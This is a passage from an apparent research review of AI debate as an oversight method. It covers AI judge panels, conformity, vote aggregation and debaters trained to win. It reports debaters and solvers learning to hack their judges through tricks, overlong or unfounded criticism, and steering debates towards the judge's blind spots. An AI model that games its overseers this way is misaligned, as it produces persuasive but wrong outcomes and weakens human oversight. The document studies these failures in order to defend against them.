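Carro and colleagues also built panels of three or seven AI judges. They instructed each judge to hold either the correct or the mistaken general belief, and gave each belief a one-judge majority in half the panels. Scores near 50% therefore mostly result from the design. Some panels were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, while others mixed five models from three companies, with different personas.

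When the panels discussed, the judges gave their main points in one round, replied in the next and then gave a verdict. They all spoke at the same time.

| Panel | How it decided | Right after the debate | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 copies | Majority vote | 53.8% | No discussion |
| 7 copies | Majority vote | 56.3% | No discussion |
| 3 copies | Vote weighted by confidence | 55.3% | No discussion |
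| 7 copies | Vote weighted by confidence | 62.1% | No discussion |
| 3 copies | Discussion, must agree | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| 3 copies | Discussion, separate verdicts | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| 7 copies | Discussion, separate verdicts | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| 3 mixed models | Discussion, separate verdicts | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| 7 mixed models | Discussion, separate verdicts | 58.3% | 64.3% |

Forcing the judges to agree significantly reduced accuracy (p = 0.022). The loss was entirely in panels where most judges held the correct belief, whose accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. However, the researchers counted the 4.1% of panels that never agreed, about 16 panels, as wrong. Overall, 19 fewer panels were correct, so unfinished discussions could account for most of the loss. Organisers could avoid this part of the loss by taking a majority vote whenever a panel fails to agree.

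The gap between forced agreement (44.0%) and majority voting (53.8%) has a similar problem. The two procedures used separate runs, and about half of the gap existed before discussion started.

Discussion improved the mixed panels' results by 6 points with seven judges (p = 0.006). The gain with three judges was smaller and not statistically significant. The researchers didn't test voting in mixed panels, so a simple vote might have done as well as discussion. If seven judges who are each right 58.3% of the time made independent mistakes, their majority would be right about 68% of the time. But real judges' mistakes aren't independent. Kohli found that nine models were worth only about two independent votes.

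Seven judges were not significantly better than three under any procedure. Panels of seven with weighted votes scored 62.1%, but they had already scored 63.1% before they read the debate. When a panel split four to three, a confident minority could outweigh the majority more often, and that minority was right half the time.

Weighting votes by confidence is also riskier with AI judges than with people. The AI judges were more confident in answers that fitted the belief they had been told to hold, whether or not those answers were right. Judges told to hold a mistaken belief were therefore more confident when they were wrong.

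### Do minorities yield because they are wrong?

In three-judge panels of Claude Sonnet 4, judges who were in the minority after the debate changed their answers 25.1% of the time during discussion, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%.

These rates alone don't prove conformity, because minority judges might switch after hearing a better argument. If that were the reason, they should give up wrong answers more readily than right ones. The table compares how often minority judges who were right abandoned their answer with how often those who were wrong adopted the right one.

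| Panel | Gave up the right answer | Adopted the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 copies | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| 7 copies | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| 3 mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| 7 mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In panels made up of copies of the same model, judges with the right answer yielded at least as readily as judges with the wrong one, even though those with the right answer had been slightly more confident. Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong positions may be more persuasive in these panels. The difference in three-judge panels could easily be chance, so a more cautious reading is that being outnumbered made judges more likely to yield, and those with the right answer were no better at holding out.

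Mixed panels showed the opposite pattern, clearly so with seven judges. The reason is uncertain because the researchers varied models and personas together. The mixed panels also started more accurate, and their judges were less likely to adopt the mistaken belief they had been assigned. Some may have given up that belief easily because they already knew the right answer.

If the judges in split panels of three copies switched votes independently at the rates for optional agreement, about 21% of these panels would become unanimous behind the original majority and about 12% would change their verdict. Discussion would therefore create false unanimity more often than it changed the result.

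The researchers call their panel results preliminary. They tested only two panel sizes, and telling the AI judges to hold a belief but revise it for good reasons may have confused them. Subject experts did not check the statements. The debaters also argued for fixed claims. A debater that could choose its claims might look for one that exploits an error most of the panel shares.

### Putting people and AI judges on the same panel

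A mixed panel could combine people's variety with AI systems' knowledge. Carro and colleagues had each person join a chat with two AI judges, one arguing for each answer, without telling the person that the judges were AI. Nine of the 105 people then switched to the right answer and six switched to the wrong one. This raised people's accuracy from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could easily be chance.

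This was closer to a second debate than to an ordinary discussion, because the experimenters had given the AI judges opposite sides. The people therefore had no majority of AI judges to follow. Organisers of real mixed panels would have to consider the danger that people simply follow such a majority.

The AI judges became less accurate after the discussion. Accuracy fell from 98.8% after the debate to 88.4% after the discussion for judges with the correct belief, and from 32.6% to 24.4% for those with the mistaken belief. The judges agreed with each other in about a third of the panels both before and after the discussion. Their confidence stayed above 84 throughout, so it was a poor guide to whether they were right.

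### Speaking at once or in turn

Researchers can use moral disputes to study who changes their mind and whether speaking order affects the verdict. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) gave AI models the 1,000 everyday dilemmas that had most divided users of a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models chose among five verdicts, including that the writer was at fault, that everyone was, and that nobody was.

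GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the dilemmas in pairs, explained their verdicts and, if they disagreed, continued for up to four rounds. Because there were no separate debaters, the experiment is a better guide to discussion within a panel than to debate in front of one.

When both models answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 hardly ever changed its verdict. Paired with Gemini, it did so in 0.6% of dilemmas, while Gemini did so in 41.2%. The two had initially disagreed in only 46.4% of dilemmas, so Gemini changed its verdict in nearly nine out of ten disagreements. When they eventually agreed, it was on GPT-4.1's first verdict at least 97% of the time, so a panel of the two would have added little to GPT-4.1 judging alone.

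GPT-4.1 tended to keep a verdict it had already given, but when the models took turns, it readily adopted one it had just read. When Claude answered first, the pair agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time, compared with 66% when they answered simultaneously. When GPT-4.1 answered first, they agreed only 40% of the time.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimated these tendencies as odds ratios. A value of 1 means no effect.

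| Model | Repeating its own last verdict | Following a verdict from earlier in the same round | Following a verdict from a previous round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 9.20 | 1.30 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.03 | 1.47 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 5.21 | 0.99 |

Suppose each model would find the writer at fault 20% of the time without seeing another model's answer. If one other model had already given that verdict in the same round, GPT-4.1 would give it about 70% of the time, Gemini 57% and Claude 21%. DeepSeek-V3.2, tested separately, was less likely to give a verdict that another model had just given.

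When all three models took turns, they agreed on nearly every dilemma, but the speaking order affected their verdicts. Over 70% of the verdicts cleared the writer, GPT-4.1's usual preference, when GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last. That effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

When three judges vote by secret ballot, a debater has to persuade two of them. If the judges speak in turn and tend to follow one another, persuading the first may be enough. Having each judge record a secret verdict before the discussion would remove most of this advantage.

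Some of the agreement may have been sincere. When models that had disagreed reached the same verdict, the moral values they cited also became 30 to 60% more similar. But a model that copies a verdict may copy the reasons too, so this doesn't rule out conformity. The models had no reasoning mode, and newer ones have replaced them. The researchers ran each discussion only once, and Gemini's first verdict in a discussion matched the one it gave when judging alone only about 54% of the time, so some of its changes of verdict may have been random.

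### Discussion can change the values behind a verdict

Identical judges can also influence one another. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, had two or three copies of the same AI model discuss moral dilemmas for six rounds. The copies rated how acceptable it was to harm someone for a greater good. In dilemmas about direct harm, such as pushing one person to their death to save five, discussion raised the odds of a more approving rating by about 80%. All six models tested shifted in this direction. In dilemmas about indirect harm, such as flipping a switch, discussion did not significantly change the ratings.

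Adding more copies of the model would not cancel this shift, because they all shift in the same direction. In the doctor's case, the shift might favor telling the wife, since that breaks a promise in order to prevent harm. But breaking a confidence is very different from killing someone, so the shift may not occur in his case.

Human groups also tend to approve of such sacrifices more than individuals do. Marginal Revolution's *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (2021) reproduces the highlights of an experiment by Anita Keshmirian, Ophelia Deroy and Bahador Bahrami. Their groups reached more utilitarian verdicts, but the members' private judgments did not change, so people had agreed to verdicts they didn't necessarily accept.

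A larger experiment suggests that people sometimes do change their private views. Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019), in *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, asked 3,288 people in one study and 582 in another to rate controversial actions, including a late abortion, from 0 to 10. Groups of three had two minutes to try to agree on a rating, and then each person rated the action again in private. The members with the most opposed views had moved towards each other in groups that agreed, but not in groups that failed to agree.

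The member with the middle rating had the most influence, especially when confident. Groups were more likely to agree when the other two ratings were equally far from the middle one on either side, and agreement did not come mainly from two members overruling the third. Discussion made the average view more extreme in 41.1% of cases and more moderate in 42.5%.

A mediator needs a middle position, and a debate with two answers has none. If judges must vote for either telling the wife or staying silent, a moderate like Ben can only join one side. Organisers could instead let the panel discuss probabilities or recommend something neither debater proposed, such as giving the husband a week to tell his wife himself.

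In the earlier example, Ben's ratings were also the middle ones, at 70 for telling the wife and 30 for telling the sister, while the averages were 60 and 40. If discussion drew the panel towards its middle member, the drawback would be that the verdicts reflected Ben's unusual distinction between infections and genes more strongly than an average would.

### Sharing reasons without sharing votes

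Organisers could try to let judges share reasons while reducing the pressure to agree. After the debate, each judge would privately record a verdict, a confidence rating and the reason that mattered most. The panel would then see the reasons but not the verdicts. If Chloe had noticed that the statistic came from hospital wards, the others could take that into account without knowing which side she favoured, although some reasons would reveal the judge's verdict.

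The judges would then record a second private verdict, and the organisers would keep it alongside the first. If Ana and Ben changed their minds after reading Chloe's note, they could say what had persuaded them. If Chloe changed her vote but could give no reason, the organisers might prefer to count her first one.

Researchers could test this by randomly assigning panels so that members see only each other's verdicts, only each other's reasons, both or neither. On factual questions, they could check whether seeing reasons corrected more mistakes than it caused. On moral questions, they could measure how far judges moved after seeing only verdicts. Any shift towards the majority would then be a sign of conformity, because the judges would have learned nothing new about the case.

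## How should a panel's votes on a moral question be combined?

The organisers need an aggregation rule to combine the judges' final verdicts into one. In a close case, the choice of rule can decide the outcome. Suppose five judges hear the debate about the infected husband, and each gives a probability that it is permissible for the doctor to tell the wife (the numbers are invented).

| Judge | Probability that the doctor may tell |
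|---|---|
| Ana | 70% |
| Ben | 70% |
| David | 55% |
| Chloe | 40% |
| Elena | 5% |

A probability above 50% counts as a vote for telling.

| Rule | How it works | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | The side with more votes wins | 3 to 2 | Tell |
| Supermajority | A side needs four of the five votes | 3 to 2 | None |
| Confidence-weighted vote | Each vote counts for its distance from 50% | 45 to 55 | Silence |
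| Mean | The average probability decides | 48% | Silence |
| Median | The middle probability decides | 55% | Tell |

With an odd number of judges, the median gives the same verdict as a majority vote, unless the median is exactly 50%. Weighting votes by their distance from 50% always gives the same verdict as the mean. The organisers' main choices are therefore whether to count judges equally or by the strength of their opinions, and whether a narrow win is enough.

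### Whose values count most?

Under a simple majority, the judges in the middle matter most. The debater arguing for silence could win by moving David from 55% to 49%, without saying anything that would interest Ana or Ben. The debater arguing for telling can ignore Chloe and Elena, and even use arguments they find offensive, as long as the other three don't mind. Taking the median has the same weakness, because David is the middle judge.

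Elena has the most influence on the mean, which would be about 59% without her. If she had said 20% instead of 5%, the mean would have been 51% and the doctor could have told the wife. The debater for silence can therefore win by making Elena more extreme, perhaps with a frightening story about a patient whose secret got out, without changing anyone's vote.

Elena could also exaggerate on purpose. A scoring rule like Michael and colleagues' can discourage this on factual questions, but it can't penalize her when there is no correct answer to score against. If the panel uses the median, she has no reason to exaggerate, because 5% and 45% have the same effect.

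The mean does have the advantage of reflecting how strongly each judge holds a view. If Elena has seen what happens when a clinic leaks secrets, and David hardly cares either way, counting their votes equally discards information that may matter.

A confidence-weighted vote rewards debaters for making sympathetic judges more confident. If the debater arguing for telling raised Ana and Ben from 70% to 80%, telling would win by 65 to 55, although no judge had changed sides. Raising a sympathetic judge's confidence is probably easier than converting an opposed judge. Confidence may also reflect a judge's temperament more than the quality of their reasons. Even on factual questions, weighting by confidence added little to the accuracy of Carro and colleagues' human panels, and weighting by past accuracy did little to improve the accuracy of Kohli's AI judges.

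The result also depends on how the organisers measure confidence. If they weight each vote by the probability the judge gives to their own side, David's vote is worth 55 instead of 5, and telling wins by 195 to 155. The organisers should choose the scale before they see any votes.

A supermajority rule lets a minority block a verdict. In *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* (2006), the philosopher Christian List explains that such rules make sense when one mistake is worse than the other, which is why criminal courts often use them to avoid convicting innocent people. In the doctor's case, it isn't clear which mistake is worse, because the doctor can't take back a secret once it's told and the wife may not recover from the infection if she isn't warned.

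The outcome when neither side gets four votes is just as important. If the doctor then stays silent, the debater for silence needs only two judges and can concentrate on raising doubts. This rule also wouldn't treat similar cases more consistently than a simple majority would. If 60% of a large pool would let the doctor tell, a random panel of five reaches four votes for telling 34% of the time and four votes for silence 9% of the time. Two panels would rarely reach opposite verdicts, but about 45% of the time only one of two wives in the same position would be warned, compared with 43% under a simple majority.

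### When one judge's scores are corrupted

AI judges sometimes give scores that reflect a malfunction instead of an opinion. In *ROPOLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) studied panels with this problem. For example, the software recorded a judge's garbled answer as a zero on every criterion. On one set of questions, this happened 0.6% of the time on average. On another, the smallest judge failed this way 33% of the time.

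A single failure can change a panel's mean score a lot. If a judge on a panel of five would have said 60% and the software records zero, the mean falls by 12 points. Acharya and colleagues prove that if scores have no upper or lower limit, one biased judge can move the mean by any amount, however large the panel.

They recommend the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance from all the judges' scores. When each judge gives one score, this is the ordinary median, but it is more useful when judges score several criteria. Suppose most judges give a debater about 2.5 out of 5 for both evidence and clarity, and a faulty judge gives 0 and 5. Each score is possible, but the pair is far from all the others, so it has little influence on the geometric median. A minority of faulty judges cannot move the geometric median arbitrarily far.

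To test this, the researchers had 13 AI models score chatbot answers, grouped the models into panels of three and replaced some scores with artificial ones. In one test, they corrupted 30% of the judges' scores by randomly setting each criterion to its lowest or highest value. The geometric median's typical error was about 19% lower than the mean's (1.18 against 1.45). In tests with extremely large scores, the mean's error was sometimes hundreds of times larger, but organisers could prevent that by rejecting impossible scores. With no corrupted scores, the geometric median's error was up to 6.4% larger than the mean's. The mean was also slightly better when the researchers added random noise that didn't favor high or low scores.

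These tests used artificial corruption, and the researchers say testing the method on natural failures is the most important next step. Their panels of three judges were worth only about 1.5 effective votes, so a shared bias could easily corrupt two judges at once, which would pull the geometric median toward their votes.

A more basic problem for moral questions is that the method assumes there is a true score and that most judges are close to it. Elena's 5% would lose its influence just as a score caused by a malfunction would. Before using a rule like this, the organisers should read the reasons behind any unusual score. They can throw out a garbled answer, but if Elena explains that patients will stop coming to the clinic, they should count her score as an opinion.

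### When a majority's reasons contradict its verdict

So far, the judges have voted only on whether the doctor may tell. They could instead vote on the reasons, which can change the outcome.

In the other dispute, a patient hides a hereditary disease from her sister. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe agree that the doctor may tell the sister only if two premises are both true: the danger to the sister outweighs the promise to the patient, and telling her does not violate her right not to know about her own genes.

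| Judge | Does the danger outweigh the promise? | Does telling respect her right not to know? | May the doctor tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion that follows from them, even though each judge is consistent. This is called the *discursive dilemma*. The doctor may tell the sister if the panel votes on the premises and derives the verdict from them, but must stay silent if the panel votes on the conclusion.

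*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) illustrates the problem with a court case about a broken contract and a more extreme example in which three employees must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each thinks they should do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each rejects a different premise, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But every premise has a two-to-one majority, so voting on the premises would commit the group to a sacrifice that nobody supports.

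The reverse can also happen when any one of several reasons is enough. In one of List's examples, legislators all want to protect a natural habitat, but for different reasons. A majority rejects each reason, so voting on the reasons would leave the habitat unprotected.

List and Pettit consider voting rules that accept any combination of consistent opinions, treat all judges equally and apply the same method to every question. They prove that no such rule can settle every question and always keep the group's answers consistent. Voting on the premises does not treat every question the same way, because the panel derives its conclusion instead of voting on it. If the panel votes only on the conclusion, it takes no joint position on the reasons.

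These conflicts may be fairly common. If each judge independently has a 65% chance of accepting each of two premises, a panel of three accepts both premises 52% of the time but accepts the conclusion in a direct vote only 38% of the time. The two methods disagree in about 13% of cases. With seven judges, they disagree in about 31%. Real judges' opinions are correlated, so the true figures will differ, but a larger panel doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

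### Who should choose what the panel votes on?

Neither voting on the conclusion nor voting on each premise is always more accurate. Suppose both premises are true and each judge has an independent 65% chance of recognising that each is true. A judge then recognises both only 42% of the time, so a large panel will usually reach the right conclusion only if it votes on the premises.

List also describes a case where voting on the conclusion works better. A space agency's experts may correctly tell that a shuttle has a fault but disagree about which part is to blame. If they voted on each part separately, a majority would clear every part and the agency would approve an unsafe launch. Similarly, several judges may sometimes correctly sense that the doctor shouldn't tell the sister but disagree about why.

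Voting on premises is easier to manipulate than voting on the conclusion. If Ben wants the doctor to stay silent, he can pretend to believe the danger doesn't outweigh the promise. That premise then fails by two votes to one, and he gets the verdict he wants. When the panel votes only on the conclusion, he has no reason to lie. List notes that if all the judges care mainly about the outcome and vote tactically, both methods produce the same verdict.

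The debaters can exploit premise voting as well. The debater for telling can win the first premise with Ana's and Ben's votes, and the second with Ana's and Chloe's, without persuading two judges that the doctor should tell. The debater for silence needs to defeat only one premise, so it has a reason to argue for extra premises, such as that nobody else could warn the sister. If the organisers let the debaters write the list of premises, the debate may turn into an argument about what belongs on the list.

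The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*, propose that judges discuss the problem when it arises and take a "metavote" on which method to use. They suggest considering, among other things, whether the outcome or the reasons matter more and how serious the consequences are. This makes the choice open and deliberate. But by then the judges may know which method favors their side. Ben and Chloe both want silence, so they could outvote Ana and choose to vote on the conclusion, and the metavote would have the same result as voting on the conclusion from the start.

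It would be safer for the organisers to choose the method and fix the premises before the debate, after consulting people on both sides of the issue. The method should depend on what the verdict is for. Pettit asks in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* whether reason should discipline each member or the group as a whole. If a hospital will use the verdict as a policy for later cases, the group's reasons must be consistent, which favours voting on premises. If the doctor only needs an answer about one patient, a direct vote may be enough.

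A combination of the two would probably suit most moral debates. The panel could first vote on factual premises, such as how likely the sister is to carry the gene and whether early treatment helps. Each judge would then accept those findings and vote on whether the doctor may tell. The panel would reason together about facts, where its members are more likely to be reliable, and Ben and Chloe would not have to agree on an official theory of promises or of the right not to know.

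### When neither side deserves to win

A judge may think that both debaters made a good case. If the organisers allow only two answers, the judge's vote cannot record that opinion.

*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) studied a similar problem in fact-checking. The test included 150 claims that human annotators labelled as having conflicting evidence. One claim was that face masks cause a dangerous lack of oxygen. The evidence contradicted this for healthy people, but included a warning about people with lung disease wearing one type of mask for long periods.

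Xu first let the AI judges call a claim supported, call it refuted or say that there was too little evidence. A single judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, took a side on 84.0% of the conflicting claims. A panel of three, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini added, took a side on 88.7%. The increase does not show that voting hides conflict, because no judge could give a "conflicting" verdict for the majority to suppress. Xu attributes the increase mostly to a leaning that the judges shared. The two extra models may also have been readier to take sides than Haiku was. On a second dataset, the panel and the single judge took sides equally often.

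The better evidence of suppression comes from tests in which the judges could answer "conflicting". The panel then took a side on only 28 of the 150 claims, or 18.7%. Xu had all three votes for 27 of these. All three judges took the same side in 14, and in the other 13, two judges outvoted a third who had declined to take a side. Majority voting therefore suppressed some refusals to take a side, but adding the "conflicting" option made a much larger difference than changing the voting rule could.

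Xu also tried recording a claim as conflicting whenever any judge said so. The panel then took a side on only 10.0% of the conflicting claims, but its accuracy on clear claims fell from 78% to 67%. In a debate, this rule would also let a losing debater avoid defeat by confusing one judge. Judges' confidence is little help in identifying the panel's mistakes. It averaged 0.90 when the panel wrongly took a side and 0.93 when it rightly did, and the panel was 96% confident in its verdict on face masks.

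Newer models also take sides on conflicting claims. Claude Sonnet 5 did so on 30.0% of them and GPT-5.6 Terra on 29.3%, even though the instructions strongly encouraged the answer "conflicting". When Xu asked each of the two models separately whether the evidence on those claims pointed both ways, the answer was yes in more than 60% of cases. With neutral instructions, the four newer models that Xu tested took a side on 59% to 64% of the conflicting claims. All these figures depend on the annotators' labels, which nobody has independently checked.

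Organisers of moral debates could copy the separate question, although conflicting values aren't the same as conflicting evidence. After choosing a side, each judge would say whether a reasonable person could choose the other. If the panel votes three to two for telling and all five judges say that silence is also defensible, the doctor gets an answer and knows not to treat it as settled.

### Should the panel report one verdict or the whole split?

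Developers who use debates for training need to turn the panel's votes into a numerical reward for each debate. The share of votes is more informative than the verdict, which gives a debater the same reward for winning five to four as for winning nine to nothing. If the pool of judges is evenly divided, luck alone gives a win-or-lose reward a standard deviation of 0.50, compared with 0.17 for the share of votes from nine independent judges.

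Rewarding debaters by their share of the votes also reduces the gain from biases the judges have in common, which a majority vote can amplify. It reduces the gain from a better argument too, but it reduces the effect of luck by more. Because every extra vote counts, a debater has a reason to address Chloe and Elena even after persuading the other three judges.

Developers should also read the judges' reasons, which might show, for example, that several judges were persuaded by the same irrelevant statistic. But they should not show these reasons to the debaters, who could use them to tailor later arguments.

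People deliberating about a moral question need the judges' reasons more than the vote count. *Five to Four* (2014) asks why a bare majority of judges should settle questions about rights, and finds the usual defences unconvincing for courts. Majority voting is efficient, but so are other procedures, and it isn't obviously the best way to find the right answer. It respects political equality among citizens, but judges aren't voting as ordinary citizens. That last defence would work better for an AI debate if the organisers drew the judges at random from the people the verdict affects. Otherwise, a three-to-two vote does little to justify the verdict to the two outvoted judges, or to someone it affects, such as a husband whose secret a doctor reveals.

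The minority may also have noticed something important. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), several AI jurors separately reviewed the same reasoning. Keeping only the points that most of them made gave the fewest false alarms but caught 38% to 63% of what the jurors should have found. If only Chloe noticed that a statistic came from hospital wards, a summary of the majority's reasons would leave that out.

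*Minority Sentinel* (2026) decides when to overturn a majority vote among AI agents by examining their discussion. On a moral question, nobody could check whether the new verdict was better, so it would be safer to publish the minority's reasons and leave the vote unchanged.

One argument against publishing any reasons is that, as List points out, people who support the same policy can quarrel over an official justification for it. An atheist may be glad to protect a habitat but object to a declaration that it is God's creation. The organisers can mostly avoid such quarrels by publishing each judge's own reasons, without names, instead of asking the panel to agree on a joint statement.

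For the doctor's case, the published result might show that three of the five judges would let the doctor tell the wife, and that the other two feared patients would stop coming for treatment. It could also show that four of the five would first give the husband a week to tell her himself, which the doctor would probably find more useful than the verdict.

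## Do these safeguards hold when debaters are trained to win?

Most researchers have tested judges with debaters that were not trained to win. But developers who use debate for training reward debaters for winning, including when they win because the judge made a mistake.

Suppose a judge of the doctor's case sees through 99% of misleading arguments. A debater that submits one at random fools the judge 1% of the time. If it writes 100 varied ones and submits the one the judge likes best, the chance that at least one fools the judge is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Training has a more lasting effect because it makes the debater more likely to reuse the kinds of argument that win. A mistake the judge used to make once in a hundred debates can then end up deciding most of them.

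Experiments with untrained debaters mostly measure a judge's *average-case reliability*, which is how often the judge is right about ordinary arguments and questions. Training debaters to win rewards them when the judge errs in their favor, so it tests the judge's *worst-case reliability*, which is how well the judge does on the arguments and questions most likely to cause a mistake.

Some of the judging errors that a debater could exploit aren't rare. For example, the rhetorical devices that Liu and colleagues tested swayed ordinary readers. A debater in training would keep whichever devices worked best on its actual judges.

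### Steering the debate towards the judge's mistakes

In a *recursive debate*, the debaters break a claim into smaller ones, choose one to dispute, and repeat until the remaining question is simple enough for the judge. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) explains that this saves effort, because the debaters follow only one branch of the argument and people judge only the final sub-problem. But choosing the branch lets the debaters influence which question the judge answers.

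Suppose two debaters are arguing about how many primes are in a range, and the judge is right about every number except 91, which the judge believes is prime (it is 7 × 13). Alice is honest and gives the correct count for each half of the range. Bob disputes the count for the half that contains 91, and they repeat this until only 91 is left. Alice says that 91 isn't prime, the judge disagrees, and Bob wins. Bob can win every debate about a range that includes 91, even though the judge is almost perfectly accurate on average.

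A longer argument gives a dishonest debater more places to look for a question the judge will get wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes a natural way to split a calculation in two at each level, so a calculation of a million steps has about 20 levels and roughly a million possible final questions. If the judge gets one in a thousand of those questions wrong, a dishonest debater has about 1,000 to aim for.

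In a moral dispute, the debaters can also steer the debate towards a judge's values. They might split the question of whether the doctor may tell the wife into whether the danger is serious, whether anyone else could warn her, and whether the danger outweighs the promise. If Chloe is the judge, the debater for silence would want to end on the promise, and the debater for telling on the danger.

According to Carro and colleagues, Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win. They suggest on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce this risk. They also argue that judges must be reliable in the worst case, on any claim a debater could steer them to.

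A jury could help if its judges have different blind spots. If one judge wrongly believes that 57 is prime, another 91 and the third 119, the majority is still right about every number, so Bob can't steer the debate to one the jury gets wrong. But if all three are wrong about 91, the jury is no better than a single judge.

The same applies to the million final questions. If three judges each misjudge one question in a thousand and their errors are unrelated, the majority misjudges only about three of the million. But if all judges share a tenth of their errors, about 100 errors remain however many judges the organisers add, and a debater needs only one of them.

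Voudouris, Witte and Akata leave open how juries should use their members' confidence, how diverse the members should be, whether they should talk to each other, and whether to combine people with AI systems. Carro and colleagues' panel experiments offer early evidence on all four questions, but they did not test panels against debaters that can search for a panel's weak points.

Mathematical guarantees usually assume that the judge is right, so they don't remove the problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proves a worst-case guarantee, but treats human judgment as an oracle, a source whose answers the proof accepts. Even under that assumption, a debate with d levels catches a false answer with probability ρ⁻ᵈ, where ρ measures how easily changes in the answers to subquestions alter the overall answer. If ρ is 2 and there are five levels, one debate catches the false answer about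 3% of the time, and organisers would need about 95 independent debates to have a 95% chance of catching it.

In its outline of how developers might use debate to argue that an AI system is safe, UK AISI explicitly assumes that human input is reliable enough on the questions that reach the judge. The outline excludes questions involving value judgements and covers only uses where a few mistakes can't do serious harm. Average-case reliability may be enough for those uses, but it is less reassuring for someone who depends on a single verdict, such as the wife of an infected patient.

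A recursive debate can also drift away from the original question without any debater intending it. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small language models to debate questions about long passages. One model broke each claim into smaller ones, a second estimated how likely each was to be true, and the first then chose which to pursue. The smaller claims drifted away from the ones they were meant to support, and the second model's accuracy stayed at around 60%. Training hardly changed the first model, so the drift was probably due to limited ability rather than strategy, and larger models might do better.

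### Does an opponent protect the judge?

Three studies from 2026 tested AI judges against debaters trained to win. All three used tasks with checkable answers, so the researchers could see when a debater became more convincing without becoming more accurate.

Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares training a Gemini 2.5 Flash model alone with training it against a critic, which was the same model with different instructions. The model solved competition-style mathematics problems, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each answer was right. The judge stayed fixed during training and voted eight times on each solution. The share of favorable votes was the reward. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

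When the solver trained alone, the judge's approval kept rising while the solver's accuracy peaked and then fell. One trick unrelated to mathematics appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in nearly all by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Having the judge read each solution eight times did not prevent this, because all eight readings had the same weaknesses.

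With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer and the solver's accuracy held near its peak.

| How the solver trained | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge's verdicts, with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on correct answers. Developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop unless they have an answer key, which they never have for moral questions. The researchers therefore consider the stability more important than the extra 2 points.

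Part of this stability may come from slower training. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for the debates, and only half of each batch trained the solver. But the solver's accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and then stayed near that level, so slower learning is probably not the whole explanation.

The critic also learned to hack the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its criticisms grew longer, it won almost every debate, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. The researchers conclude that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless the rules restrict the debaters. They acknowledge that a short limit can stop a critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

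In the second study, described in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Wells and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on easier mathematics problems with a weaker AI judge. The model could already solve most of the problems, so they limited its hidden reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments). Its solutions became more accurate, but judge hacking also increased, as the critic learned to win with unfounded criticism.

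These results are compatible. If the critic gets the judge to reject 80% of correct solutions and 95% of wrong ones, the judge is wrong about most correct solutions but still accepts them four times as often as wrong ones. The solver therefore still has good reason to be correct.

Developers who only want a better solver may accept some lies from the critic. The Google DeepMind team can do so because it keeps the solver's first answer and discards the critic after training. But in the doctor's case, the organisers need the verdict, and unfounded criticism could decide it.

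The third study suggests that further rounds of debate can protect a judge, at least under milder pressure. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by generating many arguments and selecting those the judge scored highest. For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 replies to each criticism. That took about 52,500 model calls per question. A weaker Qwen model was the main judge.

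On programming problems, selecting more heavily for the judge's approval made the solver win more often but answer less accurately. Adding a critic removed this effect, and letting the solver reply raised its accuracy further. A reply also helped on visual puzzles but lowered accuracy on formal proofs. Debate improved accuracy more than giving the solver extra words to think with, except on the proofs, where the extra thinking worked better.

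Selecting the most effective criticisms over ordinary ones made no detectable difference. This seems to conflict with Google DeepMind's early experiments, in which a critic that didn't learn alongside the solver was no better than no critic. The results may differ because Arcadia Alignment applied less optimization pressure. It selected the best of at most 20 solutions to each question separately, so the solver couldn't learn a trick on one question and use it on the next. A solver in a long training run can do that, and may eventually learn to beat a critic that never changes.

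None of this shows that an opponent would protect a judge in a moral debate. Google DeepMind's researchers warn that when a question has no objective answer, an AI judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one.

### Changing the judge during training

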